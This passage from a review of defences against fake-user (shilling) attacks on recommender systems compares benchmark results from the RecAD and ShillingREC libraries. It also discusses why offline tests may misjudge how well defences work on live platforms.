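Researchers who propose a defence usually choose the datasets, attacks and settings themselves. A shared software library reduces this freedom by running different methods under the same conditions. *RecAD* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) presents such a library and uses it to test eight attacks and six defences. All six defences are detectors that remove accounts before training. APR and adversarial poisoning training appear only in the discussion of earlier work.

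The attack results still matter for testing training-time defences, because a defence tested only against attacks that fail anyway would appear to succeed even if it did nothing. On MovieLens 1M and Yelp, six of the eight attacks left the target items in fewer top-50 lists than before the attack. Only AUSH and Rev raised the items' exposure, which Rev increased from 3.0% to 4.6% on MovieLens 1M. On a much smaller dataset of Amazon games, seven of the eight attacks worked, and Rev and AUSH each put the targets into more than 40% of lists.

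Wang and colleagues also found that labelling accounts accurately is not the same as keeping the target items' exposure low. The three detectors that learned from labelled accounts caught between 63% and 91% of fake users, depending on the detector and attack. PCASelectUser, which uses no labels, caught at most 6%. The target items of two attacks, Average and WGAN, ranked higher after PCASelectUser filtered MovieLens 1M than before. Under WGAN, which generates fake profiles with a neural network, 83% of the accounts it flagged were genuine. Removing genuine users may explain the higher rankings, because it gives the remaining fake users more influence, as with StDenoise. But PCASelectUser removed fewer than 2% of genuine users, so the rise may also be due to chance. Wang and colleagues recommend measuring both detection and exposure.

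The 2024 review *Towards Robust Recommendation* introduced another library, ShillingREC. Its tests on click data ran four attacks against MF, NeuMF, LightGCN and SGL, with fake users equal to 20% of the genuine ones, twenty times the share in the VAT experiments. None of the tests included APR, simulated-fake-user training or any other method designed to resist fake users.

SGL comes closest to a training-time defence in these tests. It extends LightGCN with self-supervised learning, which trains the model to produce similar embeddings for each user and item across altered copies of the interaction graph. The table gives the target items' HR@50 in percent, first for LightGCN and then for SGL. CiaoDVD is a small dataset of film ratings.

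| Attack | MovieLens 100K | MovieLens 1M | CiaoDVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 0 | 1.6 / 1.7 | 0 / 0 |
| Random | 1.4 / 0 | 1.5 / 1.1 | 8.0 / 0.7 |
| Bandwagon | 1.0 / 0.1 | 1.1 / 1.3 | 14.9 / 1.1 |
| AUSH | 51.0 / 5.4 | 1.3 / 1.8 | 21.0 / 0.7 |
| Rev | 30.8 / 32.8 | 2.4 / 2.9 | 69.1 / 41.3 |

The review concludes that SGL is more robust and suggests that its self-supervised signals filter out abnormal data. The table supports this for the Random attack, but under the Rev attack, exposure was higher with SGL on two of the three datasets. StDenoise had a similar weakness.

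The two libraries also give different results for the attacks. In the RecAD tests on MovieLens 1M, Rev and AUSH were about equally strong. In the ShillingREC tests with MF on the same dataset, AUSH raised exposure from 0.8% to 44.6%, while Rev lowered it to 0.6%. Differences in attack budget, data preparation and attacker knowledge may all have contributed. Defences could easily rank differently in the two setups as well.

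Neither publication compares its figures with those in the original papers, so they don't confirm or refute the claims for training-time defences. Other researchers have used APR as a baseline, so it has had more independent testing than VAT or PamaCF. Their results were mixed, but may understate what APR can do, because authors have less reason to tune a competing method than their own.

All four recommenders in the ShillingREC tests ignore the order of a user's choices. Zhang and colleagues left LoRec, which relies on that order, out of the VAT comparison because it is hard to extend to collaborative filtering. Wang and colleagues list attacks on recommenders based on large language models, and defences for them, as future work. Results for MF and LightGCN may not carry over to order-based or language-model recommenders, which handle a user's history differently.

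### What changes on a working platform

Manipulation of online services is common enough that the press has investigated it. The survey by Zhang and colleagues cites a 2018 New York Times article on the trade in fake YouTube views and a BBC report that fake reviews could affect £23 billion of spending by British customers. It also cites a 2021 Guardian report that Facebook employees had found more than 30 cases of political manipulation on the platform, involving 25 countries. These reports show why a defence might be useful, but not whether any of the training methods discussed here would have reduced the harm.

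The experiments on those methods are all offline. *Towards Robust Recommendation* points out that researchers lack data on real fraudulent users and rely on simulated ones, so success in their tests does not guarantee success in production. The GraphRfi test on accounts flagged by Yelp was more realistic, but it also used stored reviews.

An offline test usually injects all the fake users at once, trains the model and measures exposure. A deployed system retrains repeatedly, and its recommendations affect the next round of data. Suppose an attack puts an obscure item into the recommendation lists of 1,000 genuine users, and 2% of them click on it. The next training run includes 20 genuine clicks on the item, which no denoiser should remove. If a defence halves the initial exposure, it also halves these clicks, so its benefit could grow from round to round. However, an attacker can use spare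 accounts to check whether the item has appeared and adjust the fake users before the next run.

Platforms also delete fake accounts. Mao and colleagues note that their experiments leave out obstacles such as registration costs, checks on the timing of actions, bot detection and fraud detection based on the interaction graph. If such checks remove 80% of 300 fake accounts, 60 reach the recommender. A training-time defence then faces a smaller attack, but the surviving accounts are likely to be the ones that look most genuine. Tests that inject a full set of Random profiles may therefore misjudge how much the defence adds to a platform's existing checks.

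Offline tests also leave out the attacker's budget. On Gowalla with MF, about 300 Rev accounts gained roughly 365 places in genuine users' top-50 lists across all five targets. With VAT, they gained about 155. If each account cost one dollar, VAT would raise the price of a place from about 80 cents to nearly two dollars. That might deter a seller of cheap phone cases, but probably not a political campaign.

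A platform could test a defence without exposing its users to a new attack. It could train the recommender, with and without the defence, on stored data from before it discovered and banned a group of fake accounts, then count how often each version recommends the items those accounts promoted. The test would use fake accounts from a real attack with known targets, but only a live trial could measure how the attacker responds to the defence.
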